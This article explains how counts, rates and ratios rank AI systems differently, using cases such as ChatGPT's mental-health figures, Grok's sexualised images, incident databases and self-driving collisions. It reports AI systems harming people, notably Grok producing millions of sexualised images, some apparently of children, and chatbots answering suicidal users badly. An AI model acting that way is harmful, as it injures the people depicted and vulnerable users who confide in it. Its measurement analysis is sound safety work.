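# Rates, ratios and counts: comparing the safety of AI systems of different sizes

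## What do rates, ratios and counts each measure?

A count is the number of harmful events, such as 2,000 harmful answers from an AI system in a day. A rate divides that number by the number of occasions on which harm could have happened, for instance one harmful answer per million user requests. A ratio divides one figure by another, as when a company reports that its new model gives harmful answers half as often as the old one. Two AI systems with very different numbers of users can rank in a different order depending on which measure is used.

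Epidemiologists, who study how disease occurs in populations, settled most of this vocabulary long before it was used for software. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention teaches ratios, proportions and rates as the basic measures of frequency in *Lesson 3* of its epidemiology textbook. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes the proportion of people who develop a disease over a period from the number of new cases per unit of person-time (the sum of the time researchers followed each person). Harm from a chatbot can likewise be measured as the proportion of users who receive at least one harmful answer in a month or as the number of harmful answers per million queries, but neither figure includes the number of users.

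### Formal definitions

Let H be the number of harms that a system causes in a given period. Let N be its exposure, the number of opportunities for harm in that period, which might be queries, users, tasks or miles driven. A metric f is scale-invariant if multiplying harms and exposure by the same factor leaves its value where it was:

f(kH, kN) = f(H, N) for every k > 0

The harm rate, H/N, does not change when harm (H) and use (N) are both multiplied by k, because the k cancels. If a chatbot's use and its harmful answers both triple, its harm rate stays the same. The plain count, f(H, N) = H, changes to kH under the same multiplication. Total incidents, people affected and money lost also grow with the amount of harm, and such metrics are called magnitude-sensitive.

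Economists use a similar phrase for something slightly different. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (2025) defines a measure of wealth inequality as scale independent if multiplying everyone's wealth by the same number does not change it. The paper lists population insensitivity as a separate property, which requires that copying the whole population leave the measure unchanged, so the distribution (5, 10) is exactly as unequal as (5, 10, 5, 10). Population insensitivity is closer to the definition above. Appending an exact copy of one day's query log, in which a few queries are harmful, doubles both harms and exposure, so the count doubles but the rate stays the same.

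A ratio of two rates is also scale-invariant, but it leaves out more than a rate does, because dividing removes the level of both rates. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* gives the arithmetic for 100,000 people exposed to a harmful agent. If the agent triples the rate of a disease that normally strikes 1 of them a year, it adds 2 cases a year. If the disease normally strikes 70 of them a year, raising its rate by only a tenth adds 7.

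### Three meanings of "size"

One AI system can be larger than another in three senses. Its model can have more parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) or more training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). It can be more capable, meaning that it can complete harder tasks. Or it can have greater reach, meaning that more people use it or that they use it more often. A developer can offer a small model to a billion people and its most capable model to only a handful of testers, so a writer who compares "large" and "small" systems has to state which sense applies.

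A model's size is also a poor guide to how it behaves under attack. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) tested four models as agents, able to take actions through other software, and recorded the attack success rate, which is how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, low-cost model, scored 0%, as did GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-4o mini, also low-cost, scored 48%. Differences in safety training fit this pattern better than differences in capability, although the result comes from one test suite and one family of attacks.

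### The expected-harm identity

Three factors multiply to give the total damage that a system can be expected to do:

expected harm = exposure × harm rate × average severity

Exposure times harm rate gives the expected number of harmful events. Severity is the damage one event does, and multiplying the expected number of events by average severity gives the expected damage, in dollars, injuries or another chosen unit.

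Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the same product to model AI misuse. For each route an attacker might take to do harm, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. They then subtract the harm attackers would have done without AI and add up the results for all routes. A more capable AI model could raise any of the three factors. In their central calculations for cyberattacks, AI increases the number of attempts and, on some routes, the probability of success, while the harm per success stays fixed.

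Anterola and colleagues account for reach separately, with a multiplier for how the developer releases the AI system. They set it at 1 for a system that anyone can use through a public programming interface, and below 1 for one with restricted access. It can exceed 1 for a system with open weights, where the developer publishes the parameters for download, because users can then copy the system and remove its safeguards. The researchers chose their model's parameter values for illustration, so its structure is more useful than any total it produces.

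The identity shows which factors each metric leaves out. A harm rate leaves out exposure and severity. A count of incidents leaves out severity and gives only the product of exposure and rate, so it can't distinguish a system with a high harm rate and few users from one with a low rate and many users. Total money lost includes all three factors but combines them into one number. Severity should be a separate factor because it can change independently of the rate. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) graded unsafe answers on a four-level scale of harmfulness and found that a new training method made unsafe answers rarer and the remaining ones less harmful.

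Most published safety tests produce a figure that doesn't account for exposure. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate produces far fewer failures in a rare category of request than in a common one. It therefore multiplies the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by the prevalence of such requests in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. This corrects for the mix of requests, but the result is still a frequency. Converting it to a number of harms would also require the total volume of use.

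### Two hypothetical systems

Suppose System A answers 1 million queries a day and gives a harmful answer to 1 in 10,000. System B answers 2 billion queries a day and gives a harmful answer to 1 in a million.

| | System A | System B | B compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (queries a day) | 1 million | 2 billion | 2,000 times higher |
| Harm rate (harms per million queries) | 100 | 1 | 100 times lower |
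| Count (harms a day) | 100 | 2,000 | 20 times higher |

B has 2,000 times A's exposure and a hundredth of its harm rate, so it causes 20 times as many harms. The two rankings differ because the gap in exposure is larger than the gap in harm rate. At 100 million queries a day, B would cause 100 harms, as many as A. To match A's total at B's present volume, B would have to cut its rate to 1 in 20 million.

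For one person choosing between A and B, the rate is what matters. Someone who sends 10 queries a day sends 3,650 in a year. If failures occur at random, that person has about a 31% chance of getting at least one harmful answer from A during the year, and less than a 0.4% chance from B. The number of other people who use B doesn't affect these chances.

A regulator is responsible for the public as a whole, so it needs the count. B produces 2,000 of the 2,100 daily harms, so halving its rate would prevent 1,000 harms a day, ten times as many as eliminating all of A's failures would. But the count is a poor guide to which system people should use. If all of A's users moved to B, the daily total would fall from 2,100 to 2,001. If all of B's users moved to A, it would rise to about 200,000. The regulator therefore also needs the rate, at least when its decision might move users from one product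 to another.

A developer comparing two versions of its own product should also start from the rate, because the count depends on how much the model is used as well as how well it behaves. If B's next version fails 20% less often but use grows by half, harms rise from 2,000 to 2,400 a day even though the model has improved.

Rates can be compared only if both versions faced similar queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used another model to reword harmful queries and found that rewording alone could shift the probability of a harmful answer by a factor of a hundred or more. A harm rate therefore depends on the mix of queries as well as the system. To make the rates comparable, the developer can run both versions on the same set of queries, or recalculate the rates as if both had received the same mix, which is called standardisation.

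All of these figures weight every harm equally. If A's average failure cost $500 and B's cost $20, A would do $50,000 of damage a day and B $40,000, and A would be worse on both rate and total loss.

### Where the distinction comes from

Medical statisticians argued about relative and absolute figures in the 1950s, when they were studying what smoking does to health. Poole (2010), in *On the Origin of Risk Relativism*, traces the standard advice to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues, who recommended relative measures for judging whether something causes a disease and absolute ones for judging how much a known cause matters to public health. In one study of American men, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.7 times the rate of non-smokers, and of coronary artery disease at only 1.7 times the rate. But the absolute difference was larger for coronary disease, with 363 more deaths per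 100,000 person-years among smokers than non-smokers, compared with 94 more for lung cancer. Poole conjectures that the preference for ratios delayed agreement that smoking causes heart disease, which the US Surgeon General did not affirm without qualification until 1979.

Both measures in that dispute, the ratio of rates and the difference between rates, are scale-invariant. To get a number of deaths, you have to multiply the difference by the number of smokers. Rose (1985) pointed out in *Sick individuals and sick populations* that a large group at small risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. Mothers under 30 each ran a minimal risk of having a child with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of them that they had half of the affected babies, while mothers aged 40 and over had 13%. System B is like the younger mothers in that its rate is low but its scale is large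 enough to produce more cases.

Economists had a similar but more openly political dispute over how to measure income inequality. In 1976, the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm gave political labels to the competing measures. A "rightist" measure stays the same when all incomes rise by the same percentage, and a "leftist" one stays the same when all incomes rise by the same amount. *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare* also credits Kolm with proposing "centrist" measures, which increase when all incomes rise by the same percentage and decrease when all incomes rise by the same amount.

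In *unequal inequalities revisited* (Developing Economics, 2017), Joshua Greenstein compares one person who has an income of $10 with another who has $100. If both incomes grow by 20%, the ratio between them stays at ten to one, but the gap widens from $90 to $108. Absolute measures can also give absurd results. By the size of the gap, a world where one person has nothing and another has $1 million is no more unequal than one where the two have $1 million and $2 million. Greenstein also recalculated inequality between countries with a centrist index and found that it rose from the 1960s through the 1990s, while the Gini coefficient, the usual relative measure, fell.

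Harper, King and colleagues (2010) applied the point to health statistics in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities*. Between 1990 and 2005, deaths from prostate cancer fell among both black and white men in the United States. The ratio of the black death rate to the white rate rose from 2.18 to 2.38, so relative inequality grew, but the gap between the rates shrank from 42.3 to 31.3 deaths per 100,000, so absolute inequality fell. Harper and colleagues argue that an analyst who reports only the ratio implicitly takes the position that equality matters in itself, whatever happens to the number of deaths.

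Weighting groups involves a similar choice. Inequality in life expectancy between US counties rose by 21.2% over three decades on a measure that gave every county equal weight, but fell by 10.4% on one that weighted counties by population. Anyone who averages safety figures across AI systems faces the same choice. Counting A and B equally gives 50.5 harms per million queries, which is the rate for the average product, while weighting each by its use gives about 1.05, the rate for the average query.

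## What does a harm rate per query or per user hide?

A harm rate per user doesn't by itself show how many people are affected. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a typical week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

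In September 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If the same shares applied, that would mean 1.8 million people a week with signs of suicidal planning and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. These totals are only illustrative, because the shares may have changed. OpenAI warned that its estimates could shift materially as its methods improved and its users' behaviour changed.

The old share is still in use. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied 0.15% to 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI gave no newer shares in its May 2026 update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). Its first report on teenage users followed in October, but the shares reported in the press were about time spent using ChatGPT. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used it for more than three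 hours without a break, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of the report.

### From a share to a number of people

Adding up shares of users to estimate a total can count the same person more than once. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the number of users with signs of serious mental health emergencies at roughly three million. That is about what you get by adding the two shares above to the 0.15% of users who showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, then multiplying the sum by 800 million. But OpenAI had noted that some users belong to more than one category. The true number could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the categories overlap as much as possible, to 2.96 million, if they don't overlap at all.

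Detection errors also matter more when a condition is rare. To find most of the relevant conversations, OpenAI has to accept some false alarms. If its system wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 users who had given no sign of suicidal planning, those errors alone would account for about 400,000 people, or 0.05% of all users, which is a third of the reported share. OpenAI published no error range, so "around a million" is a fairer reading of its figure than "1.2 million".

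A weekly total is a poor guide to the annual total. With 1.2 million people a week, the annual total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every week, to about 62 million, if different people appeared each week.

### Distress is not failure

These figures describe users and don't measure how well ChatGPT responded. Someone who mentions suicidal plans counts towards the 0.15% whether ChatGPT gives a careful answer with a helpline number or a dangerous answer. Counting failures would also require knowing the share of these conversations that ChatGPT handled badly.

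OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut the share of answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about suicide, self-harm, psychosis and mania, and by about 80% in conversations that showed emotional reliance on the chatbot. It did not publish the share before or after the update, so readers can't tell how many failures remain. If 1.2 million people each had one conversation a week about suicidal plans and the old version failed in 10% of them, a 65% cut would take weekly failures from 120,000 to 42,000. If it failed in 1%, the same cut would take them from 12,000 to 4,200.

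OpenAI did give absolute scores for its tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the old version complied with the guidelines 77% of the time and the new one 91%. But OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to provoke bad answers, and it warned that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, so we can't multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people and report 108,000 failures a week. Experts also disagree about what counts as a failure, and the clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI reached the same verdict only 71–77% of the time.

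The May 2026 update is even harder to convert because OpenAI reported the gain in safe answers, not the drop in unsafe ones. It said performance improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative gain, safe answers could have risen from 40% to 60%, which would remove a third of the failures, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three-quarters of them.

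### The break-even rule

Even without a starting level, it is possible to work out how much growth would cancel an improvement. Let N be the number of sensitive conversations in a week and p the share that the system handles badly, so that weekly failures are Np. If use grows by a factor g and the failure rate falls by a fraction r, the new total is

gN × (1 − r)p = g(1 − r) × Np

Total failures fall only if g(1 − r) is less than 1, which means that g has to stay below 1/(1 − r).

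| Cut in the failure rate (r) | Growth in use that cancels it (g) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 65% | 2.9 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion users is a factor of 1.5, well below the 2.9 that would cancel a 65% cut in the failure rate. If the cut lasted and sensitive conversations grew in line with users, ChatGPT's weekly failures would now be about half what they were before the update. Neither condition is certain. Because the failure rate is per sensitive conversation, the factor g has to measure growth in sensitive conversations, which could grow faster than the number of users if people confide in chatbots more.

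The rule applies to each new model. Suppose use grows by 50% a year and each year's model fails 30% less often than the last. Total failures then rise by 5% a year, since 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05. After five years the failure rate is 83% lower, but total failures are 28% higher. If average severity also changes, by a factor s, total harm falls only if g(1 − r)s is less than 1, where g is the growth factor for use (here 1.5) and r is the fractional drop in the failure rate (here 0.3).

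### The aviation precedent

Aviation had the same problem in the 1990s, when air traffic was growing faster than the accident rate was falling. In 1997 the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security repeated Boeing's projection that, unless the accident rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere in the world almost every week by 2015. The commission called for an 80% cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. By the rule above, a cut of that size would keep the number of fatal accidents constant if traffic grew fivefold.

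The weekly crashes that Boeing projected did not happen. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint programme of the US government and the industry, calculated that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. In 2015 airliners had fewer than 20 fatal accidents worldwide, although traffic had grown a great deal. This doesn't make Boeing's arithmetic wrong, because the projection assumed a constant rate and the rate fell. It is harder to say how much of the fall was due to the campaign, because airlines were also replacing old aircraft with safer ones.

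### Reviewers and emergency services

The people who review dangerous conversations can handle only so many a week, however small a share of all traffic those conversations are. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" at OpenAI that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones.

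Suppose a team could review 100,000 users' conversations a week. If OpenAI's systems flagged 1.2 million users, the team would reach about 8% of them. If the user base grew and the share of users in distress stayed the same, the systems might flag 1.8 million. The team would then reach less than 6%, and the number of flagged users whose conversations nobody reviewed would rise from 1.1 million to 1.7 million. Each user in distress would be less likely to get a person's attention, so growth can raise the harm rate itself when the safeguards include a team of fixed size.

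Several of OpenAI's safeguards include human review. In 2025 OpenAI described a small team that reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to hurt others. The team could ban accounts and refer cases to the police, though it did not then refer cases of self-harm. Trained reviewers also take part in OpenAI's process for alerting parents. Automated review is much easier to expand as use grows, and OpenAI has used AI judges to look for misbehaviour by its models across millions of conversations. But if a person still has to decide what to do about each serious case, a better detector gives the reviewers more work.

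A company also has to look for a problem before it can count it. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI at first did not see how many disturbing conversations were happening. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

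Alerts to parents have also failed to arrive in tests, although it isn't clear that a shortage of reviewers is to blame. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, for safety reasons and because of the service's scale, and that most of the tests had probably ended by then. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit that runs the institute, answered that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert.

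Crisis lines have limited staff as well. ChatGPT refers people with suicidal thoughts to the 988 line in the United States and to Samaritans in Britain. If 1% of 1.2 million such people called in a given week, crisis lines around the world would receive 12,000 more calls. With 1.8 million people, they would receive 18,000 more. Someone planning shifts at a helpline needs to know the number of extra calls in their own country, and can't work that out from a share of users alone.

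### Estimating a total from a sample

When a company publishes no totals, outsiders can sometimes estimate them. In late December 2025, users of the social network X flooded its chatbot, Grok, with requests to undress the people in real photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. It classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives a total of 3,002,712, which comes from applying that share to all the images. The sample also included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to an estimated 23,338 among all the images.

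Each image in the sample stands for about 231 images on X, so chance has a proportionally much bigger effect on the smaller estimate. A standard 95% confidence interval for all sexualised images runs from about 2.97 million to 3.03 million, or 1% either way. For images of children, it runs from about 19,000 to 28,000, or roughly 20% either way.

These intervals account only for sampling error, and labelling mistakes could matter more. CCDH used an AI tool to classify the images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. If 5% of the images the tool flagged were not sexualised, and it missed no sexualised images, the total would drop by 150,000, about five times the sampling error. In SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson called the sample "manually reviewed". Both descriptions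 could be true if people checked the tool's labels.

The definition makes an even larger difference. CCDH counted any photorealistic image of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as more explicit images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in *The New York Times*, gives a separate, conservative estimate that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. Their figure is well below CCDH's total, which also covered men and children and a slightly longer period.

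CCDH did not look at the users' requests, so its total mixes altered photographs of real people with images that Grok generated from text alone. The AI-written summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, nevertheless describes all 3 million images as non-consensual. The database counts the whole episode as one incident.

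Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Elon Musk, X's owner, drew attention to the image feature on 31 December, and 14 times as many in the next nine days. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that 53% of a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. If that share was about the same in both nine-day periods, the number of such images also rose about 14-fold, with no change in how Grok handled a given request.

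AI Forensics found that the share had dropped below 10% by 13–14 January, after X added restrictions. That is a cut of at least 81%. An 81% cut would offset fivefold growth in use, but offsetting 14-fold growth would take a cut of 93%. X had also limited Grok's image generation to paying users, so the number of images fell as well as the rate.

### What users would otherwise have done

There is still good reason to care about rates, because a large total can come from wide use of a safer product, as with System B. OpenAI makes the related point that distress exists in every society and will turn up in any service with enough users. Many of the 1.2 million people would have suicidal thoughts even if they didn't use ChatGPT.

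A fair assessment would therefore compare a system with whatever its users would have turned to without it, such as a search engine, another chatbot, a friend or nothing at all. If the system fails at rate p over N conversations and the alternatives would have led to the same harm at rate q, the system adds N(p − q) harms, where a negative result means that it prevents harm. Suppose that 2% of 1.2 million sensitive conversations in a week go badly, which makes 24,000 failures. With that same count, the system prevents 12,000 harms a week if the alternatives would have gone badly 3% of the time, and adds 12,000 if they would have gone badly 1% of the time. More use would increase the harm prevented in the first case and the harm added in the second.

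But q is very hard to measure. Michigan Public reported on the death of a woman who had told nobody but ChatGPT how badly she was suffering. Without a chatbot, she might have confided in someone who could help her, or in no one. Finding out how often each happens would require comparing similar people with and without access to a chatbot, which can't be done with totals from a company's own traffic.

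The argument is weaker for Grok. Tools for making fake nude images already existed, so some users would have made theirs elsewhere. But one of the largest forums for such material hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues, while Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Videos and images aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of Grok's images would not otherwise have existed. AI Forensics also found that simple requests were enough to get them. When the likely alternative is that no image gets made, q is close to zero and the total is a good measure of the harm the system added.

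## What does a count of incidents hide?

The best-known count of AI harms comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Its editors recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Until 2022, the yearly number stayed below 100. These totals are provisional because the editors keep adding cases from earlier years.

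The database continued to grow in 2026. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 around the middle of 2026. That is about 260 more in roughly eight months, though some of the additions may be older cases.

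Other collections give very different totals. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to gather news stories in many languages, logged 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged three databases, removed duplicates and reports without actual harm, and were left with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Only 2,872 of them were in the two databases that people compile by hand, and the other 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor.

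### Three factors in one number

Let N be exposure and p the harm rate, as before, and let d be the chance that a harm ends up in the database. The number of incidents that the database can be expected to contain is then

recorded incidents = N × p × d

A rise in the count can come from more use, more harm per use or better reporting, and the total alone doesn't show which. The count rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. With reporting unchanged, the harm rate fell by about half if use tripled, but rose by about 30% if use grew by only 20%. If use and the harm rate both stayed the same, the share of harms that people noticed and reported rose by 55%.

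The chance d is probably very small for most harms. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, record it and get the record to a person who will report it. The database then has to pick up the report and accept it as an incident. If each of these six filters let through half of the cases that reached it, only 1.6% would pass all six.

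Some kinds of harm are much more likely to be counted than others. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can go viral within hours. A credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where few people speak English, may never attract a reporter's attention, and the lender may replace it before anyone works out what it was doing.

The AI Incident Database also depends on a small group of people. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named contributors made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or about 40 each, and most of them send in articles they happen to read. If a few of the busiest contributors stopped, the total could fall even if AI caused as much harm as before. Few laws require companies to report incidents publicly, and Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies that provide or use the AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents.

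Even the unit of counting varies. The OECD's software groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a lawsuit months after an event can be counted as a second incident. But one entry can cover many harms, as with the millions of sexualised images Grok generated.

### A dozen entries or four million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues show that a count of incidents can be far lower than the number of harms. Using data on chatbot use, they estimated that chatbots encouraged US users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. In the OECD's monitor, after removing duplicates and general articles, they found 1 individual case in 2024 and 3 in 2025.

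These millions are probably much too high. The researchers started from ChatGPT's user numbers, scaled them to all chatbots and to the United States, and applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. They assumed that chatbots answered badly in 60% of the conversations until July 2025, a share that fell to 8% by the end of the year. The 60% and 8% come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations. Even if the true number for 2025 was a hundred times smaller, it would still be 40,000 conversations, compared with a dozen entries in the database.

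The comparison between the two years is more reliable than either total, as long as the estimates are too high by about the same factor in both. Sensitive conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, while those that went badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the harm rate fell from 60% to 33%. This suggests that each conversation had become safer, although someone who saw only the database's rise from 2 entries to 12 could conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous to confide in. The researchers are not very sure of this decline. When they allowed for rough errors in their inputs, they found a 59% probability that the harm rate fell as use grew and a 10% probability that the rate rose. In the remaining cases, the trends were too flat to classify.

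### Self-driving cars

We can only check how well a media-based count tracks what happens where a better record exists, as it does in California. Companies that test self-driving cars on the state's public roads must report every collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and also report how many miles their cars drive.

Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come mostly from the press. The comparison ran from January 2019 to February 2025, which they call 85 months, although the dates span 74. The database had at most 4 incidents in any month, while California had up to 22 collisions.

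The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Slow reporting doesn't explain this, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The researchers also sorted each month into one of six phases, which they had adapted from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from no known incidents, through rapid expansion, to a risk that is rare and under control. They did this once with the database and once with the collision reports. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was

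(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

The phases could not match in 46 of the months, because the database had no incidents in those months and California had at least one collision every month. They matched in 13 of the other 39 months. Disagreement is also unsurprising because journalists ignore minor collisions that companies have to report. The media count is a poor guide to how often self-driving cars hit something, though it might still fairly reflect the most serious crashes.

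The clearest example is Cruise, which stopped running its robotaxis in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Cruise's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AI Incident Database recorded more self-driving incidents in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the story attracted so much coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but there was no sign of the drop in Cruise's collisions.

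Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the miles driven in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, there were 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents a month stayed roughly flat, while the rate appeared to fall by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. The researchers take this as a sign that growing use, not growing danger, explains the number of incidents.

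That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The trend had a p-value of 0.274, which means that if the rate had not been changing, chance alone would produce a trend at least this steep about 27% of the time. With only 39 incidents, even the average rate could plausibly be from 1.2 to 2.3 per million miles. The rate also divides incidents from California and elsewhere by miles driven only in California, and one of those incidents is a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software.

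The text of the reports was more useful than their number. From it, the researchers could tell when Waymo's cars first appeared in California's record, when Cruise expanded in the state and when it left. These are changes in exposure, which a count leaves out.

### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

No agency measures how much people use AI to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos and voices, so Abraham and colleagues needed a substitute measure. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. Since old software falls out of use, they halved the weight of a star every 24 months.

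They then estimated how many incidents to expect each month, given the stars, the number of Google searches for "deepfake" and the general trend over time. They treated any difference between the actual and expected numbers as a change in risk. Deepfake incidents, of which the database has 296, were rare until 2022 and surged in 2023. The adjusted measure jumped earlier, in March 2022, and was higher on average for the remaining 43 months of the data.

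The date of the jump is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the analysis with different assumptions about how fast stars lose weight, the date moved to February 2022 or September 2021. They link the jump to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute an explosion of deepfakes in 2023 to Roop.

The last months of the data are even harder to interpret. From February to September 2025 there were 13.2 incidents a month, more than in any earlier period, yet the adjusted measure was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky or the number of stars had just grown faster than the number of incidents.

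Stars can't settle that question, because they measure interest in a program, not use. A student who stars a program and never installs it counts as much as a criminal who makes a thousand fake videos with it. Stars also don't reflect deepfakes made with other tools. When X's users flooded the site with Grok's images, the harm grew enormously, but none of those users needed a program from GitHub. In an analysis like this one, such an episode would look like a sudden rise in harm per star.

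### Open-weight models

Open-weight models have a more general version of the same problem. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can count every query, even if it doesn't publish the number. Once the developer releases the weights, people can run the model on their own computers, and nobody can count all the queries.

Download figures are only a rough guide to how much a model is used. One download can end up with a hobbyist who tries the model once, or inside a product with millions of users. People can also pass on copies that the original site doesn't count, and automated systems can download the same file many times. Suppose a model has 500,000 downloads and causes 50 harms a day. The harm rate is 10 per million queries if each copy answers 10 queries a day, but 100 times lower, at 0.1 per million, if each copy answers 1,000.

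The figure of 50 harms would also be a guess. A victim of a fake video rarely knows which model produced it, so many incidents involving open-weight models never get linked to a particular one. A short list of incidents for such a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe. The list could be short because few people use the model, because it does little harm or because nobody can trace the harm back to it.

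Even a good count is of limited use when no one controls every copy of a system. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within days after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. But Abraham and colleagues point out that deepfake programs had already spread through thousands of copies before regulators took an interest, and no company or agency can recall them.

### Incidents compared with use

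The most ambitious attempt to relate incidents to use for AI as a whole comes from the insurance industry. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an equivalent of road deaths per mile for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. No single source has the necessary data, so they combined several sources into one index of incidents and another of use.

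The incident index has four parts:

- incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI;
- lawsuits about such systems, of which 173 date from 2023 to 2025;
- OpenAI's figures on complaints it received under EU law, content it acted against on its own initiative, and reports it made to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material;
- Anthropic's figures on banned accounts and on its reports to the same clearing house.

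The usage index combines ChatGPT's weekly users, the monthly users of Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. The researchers set each series to 1 in 2023, where they had data for that year, and then averaged the series. They gave business spending double weight because the other measures mostly reflect consumers.

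Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew by a factor of 3.77 and use by a factor of 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level. To test this result, the researchers recalculated it, leaving out each series in turn.

| | Incidents in 2025 (2023 = 1) | Use in 2025 (2023 = 1) | Ratio (2023 = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All series | 3.77 | 19.26 | 19.6% |
| Lowest result with one series left out | 2.54 | 15.13 | 11.2% |
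| Highest result with one series left out | 5.94 | 33.58 | 30.9% |

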